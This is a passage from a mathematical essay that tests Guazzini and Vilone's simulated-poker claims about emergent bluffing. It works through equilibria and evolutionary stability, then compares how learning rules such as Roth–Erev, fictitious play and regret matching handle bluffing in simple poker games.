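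Engineers have long studied similar rules as learning automata, simple programs that adjust the probabilities of their actions after rewards and penalties. *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (Armstrong, 2026) describes the standard linear reward-penalty rule, which uses the same step size for both. With a step of 0.3, a win raises *P* by 30% of the difference between *P* and 1, and a loss lowers *P* by 30% of its value. The next table follows an agent that starts out calling 60% of the time with some card, then wins once with it and loses twice.

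| Rule | Start | After a win | After a loss | After another loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guazzini and Vilone, μ = 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Guazzini and Vilone, μ = 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Standard rule, step 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Standard rule, step 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Either rule at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

For example, with μ at 0.7, the win raises the agent's probability of calling from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88, the first loss lowers it to 0.7 × 0.88 ≈ 0.62, and the second lowers it to 0.7 × 0.62 ≈ 0.43. After the same three results, the agent with the higher μ calls 43% of the time and the one with the lower μ only 6%. Under the standard rule, the agent with the higher μ would call less often than the other, because it would also react more strongly to the two losses.

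Other learning rules also treat wins and losses differently. *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (Narendra, Mukhopadyhay and Wang, 2015) describes rules that adjust only slightly after penalties and one that doesn't adjust after them at all. These rules set the responses to wins and losses separately, so a designer can make an agent learn faster without making it more tolerant of losses. The same is true of the psychological learning rule in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008), where a higher learning rate means larger changes in both directions. But in the two-player poker game, the steps after wins and losses always add up to 1, so changing μ also changes the balance between them.

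This also means that no agent in this game can learn slowly, since at least one of the two steps is always 0.5 or more. Narendra and colleagues used a step of 0.015 for rewards and 0.005 for penalties in one of their simulations. A poker agent with a μ of 0.5 takes steps more than 30 times as large. Its probability of calling with a given card is above one half after any win and below one half after any loss, so it never settles at a fixed value.

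Because these steps are so large, an agent's random starting point can't explain why it would keep bluffing with its worst card. At a μ of 0.5, each call halves the influence of the card's starting probability, so after ten calls the starting value contributes less than a thousandth of the current one. An agent draws each card about 400 times in 10,000 hands.

### Results of the two-player game

Guazzini and Vilone gave player 1 a μ of 0.5 throughout and tried four values for player 2. Each match lasted 10,000 hands, and both players had unlimited money and started with random calling probabilities. Because luck strongly affects any one match, they averaged most results over many matches.

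| Player 2's μ | Matches averaged | Scale of the money chart | Winner on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10,000 | ±3,000 chips | player 1 |
| 0.48 | 100,000 | ±300 chips | player 1 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 for calling rates, a single match for money | ±200 chips | neither |
| 0.7 | 10,000 | ±2,000 chips | player 2 |

The player with the higher μ won every time, and by more when the difference was larger. Judging by the chart's scale, player 1 won at most about 0.3 chips per hand against the opponent with a μ of 0.3, and about 0.03 against the one with 0.48. The smaller figure adds up to 300 chips over 10,000 hands. In the single match between equal players, luck alone moved the totals by up to about 200 chips. So a player with a slightly higher μ is ahead on average but can easily lose a particular match.

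Both players ended with a positive probability of calling with the 0. In the 2013 article, Guazzini and Vilone again treated this as the clearest evidence of bluffing. The player with the higher μ called more often with almost every card. Their calling rates differed most for low cards and were nearly equal for the highest ones.

These calling rates are averages over thousands of matches. At a μ of 0.5, an average of 30% with a low card combines agents that have just won with the card and call more than half the time with agents that have just lost with it and call much less.

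The hand-worked updates suggest that a higher μ will lead to more calling, since the agent gains more from each win and gives up less after each loss. It is less clear why the player who calls more also wins. Guazzini and Vilone attribute it to bluffing. A player who calls with a poor card takes the pot unless the opponent has a good one. But the winner also called more often with middling cards, which win many showdowns, and the simulations do not separate the chips earned with the 0 or the 1 from those earned with the 10 or the 12. The players also differed in μ, which affects all their calling rates at once. The results therefore link winning to calling more in general, and only indirectly to bluffing.

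### The equation behind the result

Guazzini and Vilone also offer a mathematical argument, based on a mean-field approximation, which replaces random results by their average effect. Player 1's average gain per hand is

(1 − 2γ₂)ω₁ − (1 − 2γ₁)ω₂

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the players' average calling rates over all 25 cards. The γ terms are similar averages that give more weight to high cards. Each player's γ is the sum, over all cards, of the calling probability times the card's number, divided by 24².

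If both players have the same μ, their calling rates are the same on average, and the gain is zero. If player 1 has the higher μ, according to the preprint, player 1 will soon call at least as often as player 2 with every card, and the equation then gives player 1 a profit.

The equation simplifies the showdown, however. It follows from the rules of the game only if a showdown between cards *n*₁ and *n*₂ earns player 1 an average of 2(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/24 chips. That is correct when the 24 meets the 0, which is worth two chips. But the 0 always loses two chips at a showdown, and the formula makes it lose only one against the 12. The equation therefore understates the loss from bluffing with the 0 against every card except the 24.

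Izquierdo and colleagues also found in simulations that mean-field approximations were most useful for early learning with small learning rates, and could be misleading about long-run behaviour. The poker agents take large steps and play 10,000 hands, so the approximation may not describe them well. The simulated winnings do not depend on the equation, but they have less mathematical support than the preprint suggests.

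### What Guazzini and Vilone concluded

Guazzini and Vilone concluded from the two-player results that "bluffing emerges necessarily as rational strategy". They called it rational because the agent that bluffed more won more money. They also suggested that bluffing is evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small number of individuals who play differently cannot invade a population that uses it. Neither of their games contains a population in which strategies spread or die out, and each agent keeps the same μ throughout, so they inferred stability from which agent won.

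The 2009 preprint presented the agents as models of human thinking, with learning rules inspired by mental shortcuts called heuristics. In the 2013 article, Guazzini and Vilone argue more broadly that a few simple ingredients are enough for effective bluffing to appear, without most of the rules of poker. They aim to show that bluffing can arise as a mathematical property of a simple model, without any psychological assumptions. They also propose testing the model on real players and on records from online poker sites.

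The claim that the best bluffer usually wins fits the two-player game, where the agent with the higher μ bluffed more and won, but not the four-player game with one low-μ agent, where the most daring player was often the biggest loser. Guazzini and Vilone say that the second model confirms the general behaviour of the first, and a higher μ tended to bring more chips in both games. But μ controls the speed of learning in one game and the balance between wins and losses in the other, so the shared result may have different causes.

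## Was the bluffing in those simulations rational?

Guazzini and Vilone concluded from their two-player game that bluffing is rational and evolutionarily stable, and that the player who bluffs most usually wins. The game is small enough to check all three claims by calculation. They did not calculate the game's equilibrium or the calling rates at which their learning rule tends to settle, but both can be derived from the payoffs and update rules they give.

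### An equilibrium without bluffs

Whether to call with a card depends on how calling compares with folding the same card.

| Opponent | Calling earns | Folding earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| folds | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| calls with a higher card | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| calls with a lower card | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The opponent is equally likely to hold any of the other *N* − 1 cards. Let *A* be the sum of the opponent's calling probabilities on the cards above a player's own, and *B* the sum on the cards below. On average, calling then beats folding by

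1 − (2/(*N* − 1)) × (*A* − *B*)

With 25 cards, 2/(*N* − 1) is 1/12. An equilibrium strategy in this game never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. It must therefore be a best response to itself, so its own calling rates determine *A* and *B*.

1. No card is higher than the 24, so *A* is 0 and calling is better. The same reasoning works down the pack. If a player calls with every card above *n*, then *A* is 24 − *n*, and calling with *n* beats folding by at least 1 − (24 − *n*)/12. That is positive down to the 13, so the player always calls with 13 to 24.
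2. Suppose the player also calls sometimes with a card below 12. For the 12, *A* is 12 and *B* is above zero, so calling is better and the player always calls with the 12 too. But then the lowest card the player ever calls with has at least 13 certain callers above it and none below. Calling with it is worse than folding by at least 1/12 of a chip, so the player should fold it. This is a contradiction, so the player always folds 0 to 11.
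3. For the 12, *A* is now 12 and *B* is 0. Calling and folding are equally good, and the player can do either.

Every equilibrium strategy therefore folds the lowest 12 cards and calls with the highest 12, so it never plays the 0. Guazzini and Vilone treated playing the 0 as the clearest case of bluffing.

The simulated game is very similar to guts, a card game in which everyone decides at the same moment whether to "hold" or "drop". A single round of two-player guts has the same payoffs, but play repeats until only one player holds. Castronova, Chen and Zumbrun (2021), in *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker*, solved the two-player game for hands spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that the only optimal strategy is to hold with the better half of hands. Mixing at random between cut-offs does worse. For a pack with an odd number of cards, they found two optimal cut-offs, which differ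 only in whether to hold with the middle card.

### Why the lowest card has so little to gain

In the high-low game, bluffing is profitable because it makes B call A's High cards more often. In the simultaneous game, a call can't make the opponent fold, so as a bluff it can only win the ante of an opponent who was going to fold anyway.

Bluffing with the 0 earns one chip more than folding if the opponent folds and one chip less if the opponent calls, so it is better than folding only if the opponent folds more than half the time. An equilibrium opponent calls with 12 or 13 of the 24 other cards, depending on whether they call with the 12, so on average the bluff does either as well as folding or 1/12 of a chip worse. If a player starts to bluff regularly, the opponent gains by calling with the 12, which beats the bluffs, and the bluffs then lose money.

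However, the penalty for bluffing is small. Castronova and colleagues point out that with continuous hands, an equilibrium player wins money from an overcautious opponent but only breaks even against a reckless one. An agent that called with every hand against an equilibrium player would therefore be unable to learn from its results that this was a mistake.

### Where the learning rule settles

Let *W* be the chance that a call with a given card wins, because the opponent folds or has a lower card, and *L* the chance that it loses. An agent calls with probability *P*, and only then changes *P*. It adds μ(1 − *P*) after a win and subtracts (1 − μ)*P* after a loss, so the average change each time it receives the card is

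*P* × [*W*μ(1 − *P*) − *L*(1 − μ)*P*]

This is zero when *P* is 0, or when

*P* = μ*W*/(μ*W* + (1 − μ)*L*)

The second solution is the mean-field resting point, where the average upward and downward steps cancel. Setting the equation for calling probabilities in the Guazzini and Vilone preprint to zero gives the same result.

If μ is 0.5, the formula reduces to *P* = *W*, so an agent's rate of calling with a card equals the success rate of those calls. When two such agents play each other, their calling rates can be calculated from the highest card down. The 24 never loses, so both always call with it. The 23 loses only to the 24, which the opponent holds one time in 24, so they call with it 23/24 of the time. Each lower card's rate is 23/24 of the rate for the card above it, so the rate for the 0 is (23/24)²⁴, or 36%.

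With a very large pack, scaled so that cards run from 0 to 1, the chance of losing with card *x* is the opponent's total calling rate above *x*. The condition becomes

*P*(*x*) = 1 − ∫ₓ¹ *P*(*y*) d*y*

Differentiating gives *P*′ = *P*, and the calling rate with the best card is 1, so *P*(*x*) = e^(*x*−1). Agents call with the worst card 1/e of the time, or about 37%.

The next table compares these rates with equilibrium play in the 25-card game. The last column is the advantage of calling over folding against an opponent who uses the resting rates.

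| Card | Two learners with μ = 0.5 | Equilibrium | Calling minus folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | fold | −0.28 |
| 4 | 43% | fold | −0.02 |
| 8 | 51% | fold | +0.29 |
| 12 | 60% | either | +0.66 |
| 18 | 77% | call | +1.34 |
| 24 | 100% | call | +2.23 |

When a player holds the 0, the opponent calls 64% of the time. Bluffing by calling earns 0.36 − 2 × 0.64 = −0.92 chips on average and folding earns −0.64, so bluffing earns 0.28 chips less than folding. In the very large pack, the difference is 0.26. At these rates, bluffing with the worst card fails even the milder payoff test, because it earns less than folding against the opponent the agent actually meets.

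The resting-point formula does not contain the payoffs. If a losing call lost ten chips instead of two, the agents would settle at the same rates, although they should call much less. The rule also cannot compare calling with folding. A call with the 12 fails 40% of the time, and each failure makes the agent less likely to call, even though folding would have lost an ante whenever the opponent called.

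As a result, the agents call too often with their worst five cards and fold the others too often. The second mistake loses them far more chips. An agent that stopped calling with cards 0 to 4 but kept its other rates would gain only 0.01 chips per hand against a normal learner. If it also called every time with cards 5 to 24, it would gain another 0.16.

### Could another strategy invade?

Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, give two conditions for a strategy to be evolutionarily stable, as the biologist John Maynard Smith defined the term. First, a mutant playing against the established strategy must not earn more than the established strategy earns against itself. Second, if the two earn the same, the established strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

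Learners with a μ of 0.5 break even against each other, so any strategy that wins money from them can invade their population.

| Mutant | Chips won per hand, 25 cards | Chips won per hand, very large pack |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0.06 if it folds the 12, 0.09 if it calls | 0.07 |
| Best response | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The first condition fails for both mutants. In the large pack, the advantage of calling with card *x* over folding is 4e^(*x*−1) − 1 − 2/e. A player who always folded would lose 1 − 1/e, or 0.632 chips per hand. The equilibrium player calls with cards above 1/2, which adds 0.706 chips, for a profit of 0.074. The best response is to call with every card above 0.165, the point where calling becomes better than folding. That adds 0.815 chips to the always-fold result, for a profit of 0.183.

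These figures assume that the learners have adapted to each other, as they would if mutants were rare. A learner that played only against an equilibrium player would adjust its rates but still lose. In the large pack, calls with cards below 1/2 win half the time, and calls with a higher card *x* win a fraction *x* of the time. The learner's rates match these chances, so it folds many of its good cards and loses 1/12 of a chip per hand.

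However, no strategy in the 25-card game meets Maynard Smith's full definition. The best candidates are the equilibrium strategies, but each has a rival that treats the 12 differently. These strategies all break even against each other and against themselves, so the second condition fails. A population of equilibrium players could drift between different treatments of the 12 but, unlike a population of learners, could not lose money to a mutant.

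### Why the bolder learner wins

Guazzini and Vilone found that the agent with the higher μ won every pairing, and the resting rates are consistent with this. The next table gives the rates for a match between agents with μ values of 0.5 and 0.3, again worked out from the 24 downwards.

| Card | μ = 0.5 calls | Calling minus folding for this agent | μ = 0.3 calls | Calling minus folding for this agent |
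|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | +0.09 | 15% | −0.43 |
| 6 | 60% | +0.28 | 24% | +0.14 |
| 12 | 67% | +0.59 | 38% | +0.77 |
| 18 | 80% | +1.07 | 59% | +1.50 |
| 24 | 100% | +1.84 | 100% | +2.39 |

The bolder agent wins about 0.14 chips per hand, mainly because its opponent is too timid. The timid agent folds the 12 more than 60% of the time, although calling with it would be worth 0.77 chips more. These frequent folds make calling slightly better than folding for the bolder agent even with the 0, so its bluffs pass the milder payoff test in this match.

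But bluffing adds little to the bolder agent's winnings. If the agent always folded its five worst cards, it would still win about 0.12 chips per hand, so calls with those cards account for only about an eighth of its profit. Most of the profit comes from middling and high cards, although Guazzini and Vilone attributed the victory to bluffing.

In an extreme example, an agent with a μ of 1, which always calls once it has won with every card, plays a learner with a μ of 0.5 using a very large pack. The learner's card *x* beats a fraction *x* of the opponent's cards, so the learner calls with probability *x*. With a middle card, calling breaks even on average and folding always loses one chip, yet the learner folds half the time. Averaged over all its cards, the learner's calls gain it ∫₀¹ *x*(4*x* − 1) d*x* = 5/6 of a chip per hand compared with always folding, which would lose one chip per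 hand. The learner therefore loses 1/6 of a chip per hand on average.

The always-calling agent plays badly. Castronova and colleagues show that the best response to a player who always holds is to drop the worst quarter of hands, which wins 1/8 of a chip per round. The learner loses to this easily beaten opponent because its rule keeps it from calling often enough.

### Where boldness stops paying

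If the most bluffing player always won, the agent with a μ of 1 would beat every other learner. The resting rates predict that it would lose to an agent with a μ of 0.9. In a very large pack, the second agent's calling rate with card *x* is

*P*(*x*) = 0.9*x*/(0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)) = 9*x*/(1 + 8*x*)

This agent calls with the middle card 90% of the time but folds many of its worst cards. Calling instead of folding gains it ∫₀¹ *P*(*x*)(4*x* − 1) d*x* ≈ 1.03 chips, so it wins about 0.03 chips per hand. An agent with a μ of 0.8 would lose slightly, so caution helps only when both agents are very bold. Guazzini and Vilone tried values from 0.3 to 0.7, where agents fold too much and a higher μ helps correct this.

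Their mathematical argument does not account for this limit. They conclude that a player who calls at least as often as the opponent with every card will make a profit. But an agent that always calls meets this condition against every opponent, including those that beat it. With 25 cards, the best response to constant calling is to fold 0 to 5, which wins 0.14 chips per hand under the actual rules. The preprint's simplified showdown formula gives the wrong winner here, with a profit of 0.04 for the agent that always calls.

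### What a longer simulation should show

All the resting rates above are mean-field approximations, but the real agents take large steps and stop getting information about a card when they stop calling with it.

At a μ of 0.5, the calling probability, written in binary, lists the agent's results with that card, latest first, with a 1 for each win and a 0 for each loss. After two losses and then a win, for example, it begins 0.100. Ten losses in a row leave the probability below 1/1,024, so the agent will on average receive the card more than 1,000 times before calling with it again. It receives each card once every 25 hands, so the wait exceeds 25,000 hands, more than twice the length of a simulated match.

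Researchers on learning call a similar pattern the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001) proposed it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* to explain apparent risk aversion. A learner who avoids an option after bad results never finds out whether those results were typical. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that the bias remains even when the learner tries the option less often instead of avoiding it. A poker agent whose calls have been lucky keeps calling and soon corrects its estimate, while an unlucky agent calls less often and can keep its mistaken estimate for thousands of hands.

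Whether a card recovers depends on how *L* compares with μ. The chance of *k* losses in a row is *L*ᵏ, and the wait after them grows in proportion to 1/μᵏ, so such runs contribute to the average wait in proportion to (*L*/μ)ᵏ. If *L* is greater than μ, longer runs contribute more, the average wait is infinite, and the agent plays the card ever more rarely. If *L* is smaller than μ, the calling rate settles above zero.

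When two agents with a μ of 0.5 play at their resting rates, calls with the cards 0 to 7 lose more than half the time, so the agents can't keep calling with those cards at those rates. Each agent receives each particular card only about 400 times in 10,000 hands, so the bluffing that Guazzini and Vilone observed may have been partly temporary and still slowly fading when the simulation stopped.

The Bush–Mosteller rule, a related psychological model from 1955, has the same kind of problem. *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007) shows mathematically that the rule's average motion does not, in general, approximate its long-run behaviour.

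The long-run rate at a μ of 0.5 can be estimated from the average wait between calls, *h*. A loss halves *P* and so doubles the expected wait. A win changes the expected wait from 1/*P* to 2/(1 + *P*). In the long run, the average must stay the same after another call, so

*h* = 2*Lh* + 2*W* × (average of 1/(1 + *P*))

The average on the right is over the probabilities just after each call. The binary digits of these probabilities are independent wins and losses. The calling rate is 1/*h*.

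| Chance that a call loses | Mean-field rate | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 66% |
| 30% | 70% | 47% |
| 40% | 60% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | falls towards 0 |

Using the long-run rates from the 24 downwards gives a calling rate of about 38% for the 12 and 11% for the 0. These estimates are rough because they treat the opponent's rates as steady, when in fact they fluctuate. They suggest that bluffing between equal agents should decline but not disappear, because as both agents call less with low cards, the remaining bluffs succeed more often. A call with the 0 would eventually lose about 46% of the time, just under the limit of 50%.

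When an agent with a μ of 0.3 plays a bolder one with a μ of 0.5, the bolder agent calls so often that most of the timid agent's cards lose more than 30% of their calls. The timid agent's bluffs should therefore fall towards zero, and its losses per hand should grow as it gives up more playable cards. At the resting rates, it would lose about 1,350 chips in 10,000 hands, but the chart of this match extends to 3,000, which would fit a loss that grows over time.

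Running the matches for a million hands would test these predictions if the researchers recorded calling rates at several points. They would need each agent's rate as well as averages over many matches, because an average rate of 11% with the 0 could come from a large majority of agents that almost never call with it and a few that have just won.

### The best defence of the claims

Guazzini and Vilone could reply that by "rational" they meant profitable, and that they never claimed to have found an equilibrium. Against more timid learners, calling with the 0 does beat folding it. The long-run estimate also supports them. If equal agents eventually face a call only 46% of the time when they hold the 0, bluffing with it earns 1 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.08 chips more than folding. The loss of 0.28 chips at the mean-field rates would then come from the approximation.

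This defence supports a claim about adapting to particular opponents, which is the milder payoff test, but it does not show that the agents pass the stricter one. At the long-run rates, the agents fold so often that the best response is to call with every card, which wins about 0.24 chips per hand. An equilibrium player still wins at least 0.10. The claim of evolutionary stability therefore fails at both sets of rates.

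Bluffing also does not emerge "necessarily" from this game, since players never play the lowest card in equilibrium. But the simulations show that agents without psychology can keep playing weak cards, and that doing so can be profitable when others fold too much. In this game, the bluffing comes from a rule that counts wins and losses without comparing calling with folding.

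## Which learning rules arrive at equilibrium bluffing?

A rule that reacted to chips instead of wins might lead the same agents to a different bluffing rate. The high-low game is convenient for comparing rules because its equilibrium is simple. A bets with Low one time in three, and B calls two bets in three. Below, *b* is A's probability of betting with Low, and *c* is B's probability of calling. A always bets with High.

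### Counting wins and losses

Guazzini and Vilone did not apply their win-or-lose rule to the high-low game, but their formula can be used to calculate where it would settle. This calculation and the next are not from published papers, and both use only the payoffs already given. When μ is 0.5, the rate at which an agent takes an action settles, on average, at the share of times that the action wins.

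1. A's bluff wins when B folds, so *b* = 1 − *c*.
2. B's call wins when A holds Low. A bets *b* Lows for every High, so *c* = *b*/(1 + *b*).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *b* = 1/(1 + *b*), or *b*² + *b* = 1, so *b* ≈ 0.62 and *c* ≈ 0.38. Compared with equilibrium, A bluffs almost twice as often, B calls a little more than half as often, and A wins about 0.45 chips per hand instead of 0.33.

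A's bluffs pass the milder payoff test, since betting Low loses 0.15 chips on average and checking it loses a whole chip. They do well only because B folds too much. B folds 62% of the time, even though calling loses only 0.47 chips on average and folding loses one. As in the 25-card game, the learners bluff and call at the same rates whatever the stakes. At equilibrium with ten-chip bets, A would bluff with five Lows in six and B would call one bet in six.

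In a long match, the rates should drift even further from equilibrium. Because A bets every High, at least half of B's calls lose, however often A bluffs. At a μ of 0.5, those losses should be enough to make B gradually stop calling, as players with weak cards do in Guazzini and Vilone's own game. A should then end up betting nearly every Low.

### Following the payoff advantage

The replicator dynamics are equations from evolutionary biology in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than the average. In a learning agent, the types are actions, and their shares of the population are the probabilities of choosing them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, credits Börgers and Sarin with showing in 1997 that simple reinforcement learning can follow these equations. The equations therefore roughly describe agents that adjust in small steps according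 to the chips they win.

Betting Low beats checking it by (1 − 3*c*) + 1 = 2 − 3*c* chips. For B, calling is one chip worse than folding against High and three chips better against Low, for a total of 3*b* − 1 per High that A bets. With a suitable unit of time, the equations are:

rate of change of *b* = *b*(1 − *b*)(2 − 3*c*)

rate of change of *c* = *c*(1 − *c*)(3*b* − 1)

Both rates are zero at *b* = 1/3 and *c* = 2/3, so agents that start at equilibrium stay there. Agents that start anywhere else circle around that point and never reach it, because the quantity *b*(1 − *b*)²*c*²(1 − *c*) stays constant as they learn and is highest at equilibrium. It stays constant because its logarithm changes at the rate (1 − 3*b*)(2 − 3*c*) + (2 − 3*c*)(3*b* − 1) = 0. The next table shows two agents that start by choosing their actions with a coin toss.

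| Point on the loop | A bets Low | B calls |
|---|---|---|
| start | 50% | 50% |
| A bluffs most | 57% | 67% |
| B calls most | 33% | 86% |
| A bluffs least | 14% | 67% |
| B calls least | 33% | 43% |

This is the cycle between Tom and John in slow motion.

Over a full lap, the averages of *b* and *c* are exactly their equilibrium values. By the first equation, the logarithm of *b*/(1 − *b*) changes at the rate 2 − 3*c*. It returns to its starting value after one lap, so 2 − 3*c* must average zero and *c* must average 2/3. The same argument gives an average *b* of 1/3. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes the same pattern in Matching Pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Play cycles, but its average over time approaches equilibrium.

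A can be exploited at times, even though its bluffing looks perfect when averaged over a long record of these hands. When A bluffs only 14% of the time, an opponent who noticed could fold to every bet, and A's exploitability is 0.19 chips per hand.

Real agents also learn in discrete steps. Each step follows a straight line in the direction given by the equations and lands outside the curved loop, so the swings widen over time. Smaller steps slow this drift but do not reverse it.

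The chip-based rule in Guazzini and Vilone's four-player game resembles the replicator dynamics when its steps are small, but it does not compare calling with folding. In the high-low game, B's calls only break even if A bluffs with every Low and lose chips on average otherwise, so under this rule B would gradually stop calling.

### Roth–Erev reinforcement

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, studied a rule that also needs nothing but the agent's own payoffs. The agent keeps a number for each action, called its propensity. After taking an action and receiving a payoff *x*, the agent updates as follows:

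new propensity = old propensity + *x*

probability of an action = its propensity ÷ the sum of all propensities

Propensities must stay positive, so we can add three chips to every result in the high-low game. Suppose A holds Low and has a propensity of 5 for betting and 5 for checking. These add up to 10, the starting strength Roth and Erev used in their simulations.

| What happens | Chips | Added to propensity | Chance of betting Low next time |
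|---|---|---|---|
| A bets, B folds | +1 | 4 | 9/14 = 64% |
| A bets, B calls | −2 | 1 | 6/11 = 55% |
| A checks | −1 | 2 | 5/12 = 42% |

Even a failed bluff makes A more likely to bluff again, because it still adds 1 to the propensity to bet. What matters is how much each action adds over many hands. A bet adds 4 − 3*c* on average and a check adds 2, so the two are equally rewarding when *c* = 2/3, as equilibrium requires. Each hand also changes A's behavior less as the propensities grow. Once they are 500 and 500, a successful bluff raises the chance of betting only from 50% to 50.2%.

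*On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (Beggs, 2005) proves that when both players use this rule in a two-player constant-sum game, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game. (Adding a fixed amount to each player's payoffs turns a zero-sum game into a constant-sum one.) It also proves that their strategies converge if the equilibrium is unique and either involves no mixing or belongs to a game with two options per player. The high-low game meets this condition if each player chooses a plan before the deal. The table lists A's average winnings, and B's are the negative of these.

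| | B plans to call | B plans to fold |
|---|---|---|
| A plans to bet every card | 0 | 1 |
| A plans to bet only High | 1/2 | 0 |

Kuhn's three-card game does not meet the condition because it has a range of equilibria. The result about payoffs still applies, but it does not determine the first player's bluffing rate. Roth and Erev point out that, in their models, learning about complete plans differs from learning about each decision separately. A proof about plans therefore doesn't automatically apply to an agent that keeps a table of probabilities for each card.

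*Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) notes that this convergence is surprising, since Roth–Erev learning is closely related to the replicator dynamics, which only circle the equilibrium. The difference seems to come from the speed of learning. According to Beggs, the equations for Roth–Erev learning resemble Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamics, which divides each player's rate of change by that player's average payoff, so players change more slowly when they are doing well. In the high-low game, this makes play spiral in towards the equilibrium instead of circling it.

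Bowling and Veloso used the same idea in a rule called WoLF ("win or learn fast"), which Rawat describes. An agent is losing when its current strategy earns less than its past average strategy would, and it then takes larger learning steps. They proved that an idealized version spirals into equilibrium in two-player games with two actions per player. If the agents learn twice as fast when losing, the loop shrinks to a quarter of its size with each lap.

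A proof that a learning rule eventually converges is little help in predicting how agents play their first 10,000 hands. Roth and Erev's simulated players quickly reached equilibrium in a market game but stayed far from it for a very long time in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. Roth and Erev argue that this intermediate period matters more than the long-run outcome for predicting how people behave.

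Small changes to the rule can also affect the long run. Roth and Erev tried three:

- **Cutoff.** An action whose probability falls below 1% disappears for good. A run of bad luck could therefore end A's bluffing permanently.
- **Forgetting.** All propensities shrink by 0.1% after each round. Their sum then levels off at about 1,000 times the average payoff, and the agent never stops reacting to recent results.
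- **Experimentation.** Part of each payoff goes to neighbouring actions. With two actions and a setting of 0.1, A would bet Low at least about 5% of the time in the long run even if every bluff failed.

An agent with the third change would always pass the presence test, but its bluffs would come from the formula.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player tracks how often the opponent has chosen each plan, assumes those rates will continue, and picks the best response. In the high-low game, A bluffs with every Low if B has planned to call less than two thirds of the time, and otherwise never bluffs. B calls if A has planned to bluff more than a third of the time, and otherwise folds.

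Suppose A plans to bluff and B plans to fold in the first round, and a player who is indifferent repeats their previous plan. Working through the rounds by hand gives these turning points.

| Rounds played | A planned to bluff | B planned to call | Who changes plan next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 75% | A stops bluffing |
| 13 | 31% | 92% | B starts folding |
| 19 | 21% | 63% | A starts bluffing |
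| 23 | 35% | 52% | B starts calling |
| 34 | 56% | 68% | A stops bluffing |
| 58 | 33% | 81% | B starts folding |
| 71 | 27% | 66% | A starts bluffing |
| 79 | 34% | 59% | B starts calling |
| 97 | 46% | 67% | A stops bluffing |

The historical rates swing around 1/3 and 2/3, and the swings get smaller. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these rates converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. But in any single round, A's plan is to bluff either with every Low or with none. Even after a million rounds, an opponent who understood the rule could predict that plan and win chips from A.

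Adding some randomness fixes this. In smooth fictitious play, a player usually picks the better plan but sometimes picks the other, less often as the difference in payoff grows. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that the average motion of this process always leads to a single resting point in two-player zero-sum games. With enough noise, that point can be some way from equilibrium. If an advantage of a tenth of a chip per hand makes a player 2.7 times as likely to pick the better plan as the other, their formula for the most common kind of noise gives a bluffing rate of 39% and a calling rate of 70% in the high-low game. Less noise brings these rates closer to 1/3 and 2/3.

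Poker's zero-sum structure is important for this result. Hofbauer and Hopkins also show that if a two-player game is not zero-sum, even after rescaling its payoffs, at least one version of the noisy rule moves away from any isolated equilibrium in which both players mix all their actions. With three players, the noisy process can cycle even in a variant of Matching Pennies. The convergence proofs therefore do not cover games like Guazzini and Vilone's four-player one.

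Fictitious play seems to need more information than an agent has if it sees only its chips. Roth and Erev excluded it from their models because players in a sequential game see each other's choices but not their full plans. If B folds, B does not find out whether A had Low. However, Leslie (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, constructed a rule that needs no model of the game and behaves like smooth fictitious play in the long run. It runs two adjustment processes at different speeds, and in two-player zero-sum games it converges to the same kind of noisy equilibrium.

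The two players don't need to use the same rule to reach equilibrium. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence for a family of rules that includes fictitious play, even if the players learn at different speeds and only one of them can see the other's actions. If the agents experiment, they end up near equilibrium instead of exactly at it. A difference in μ gave one agent a lasting advantage in Guazzini and Vilone's two-player game, but the convergence result shows that simple learning does not always produce such an advantage.

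### Regret matching and CFR

The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the agent's current strategy earned. An agent that uses regret matching adds up the regrets for each action and chooses actions in proportion to these totals, counting negative totals as zero. Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, applies this rule at every decision point in a game. It weights each hidden possibility by the chance that the deal and the opponent's strategy lead to it.

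Suppose that in the high-low game both players start at 50%. The first update goes as follows.

1. With Low, A earns −1/2 on average by betting and −1 by checking, so the current strategy earns −3/4. The regret is +1/4 for betting and −1/4 for checking. A receives Low half the time, so the weighted regrets are +1/8 and −1/8.
2. B faces a bet from High with probability 1/2 and from Low with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Calling is worth 1/2 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1/2, folding is worth −3/4, and the current strategy is worth −5/8. The regrets are +1/8 for calling and −1/8 for folding.
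3. Only the positive regrets count, so in the second round A bets every Low and B calls every bet.

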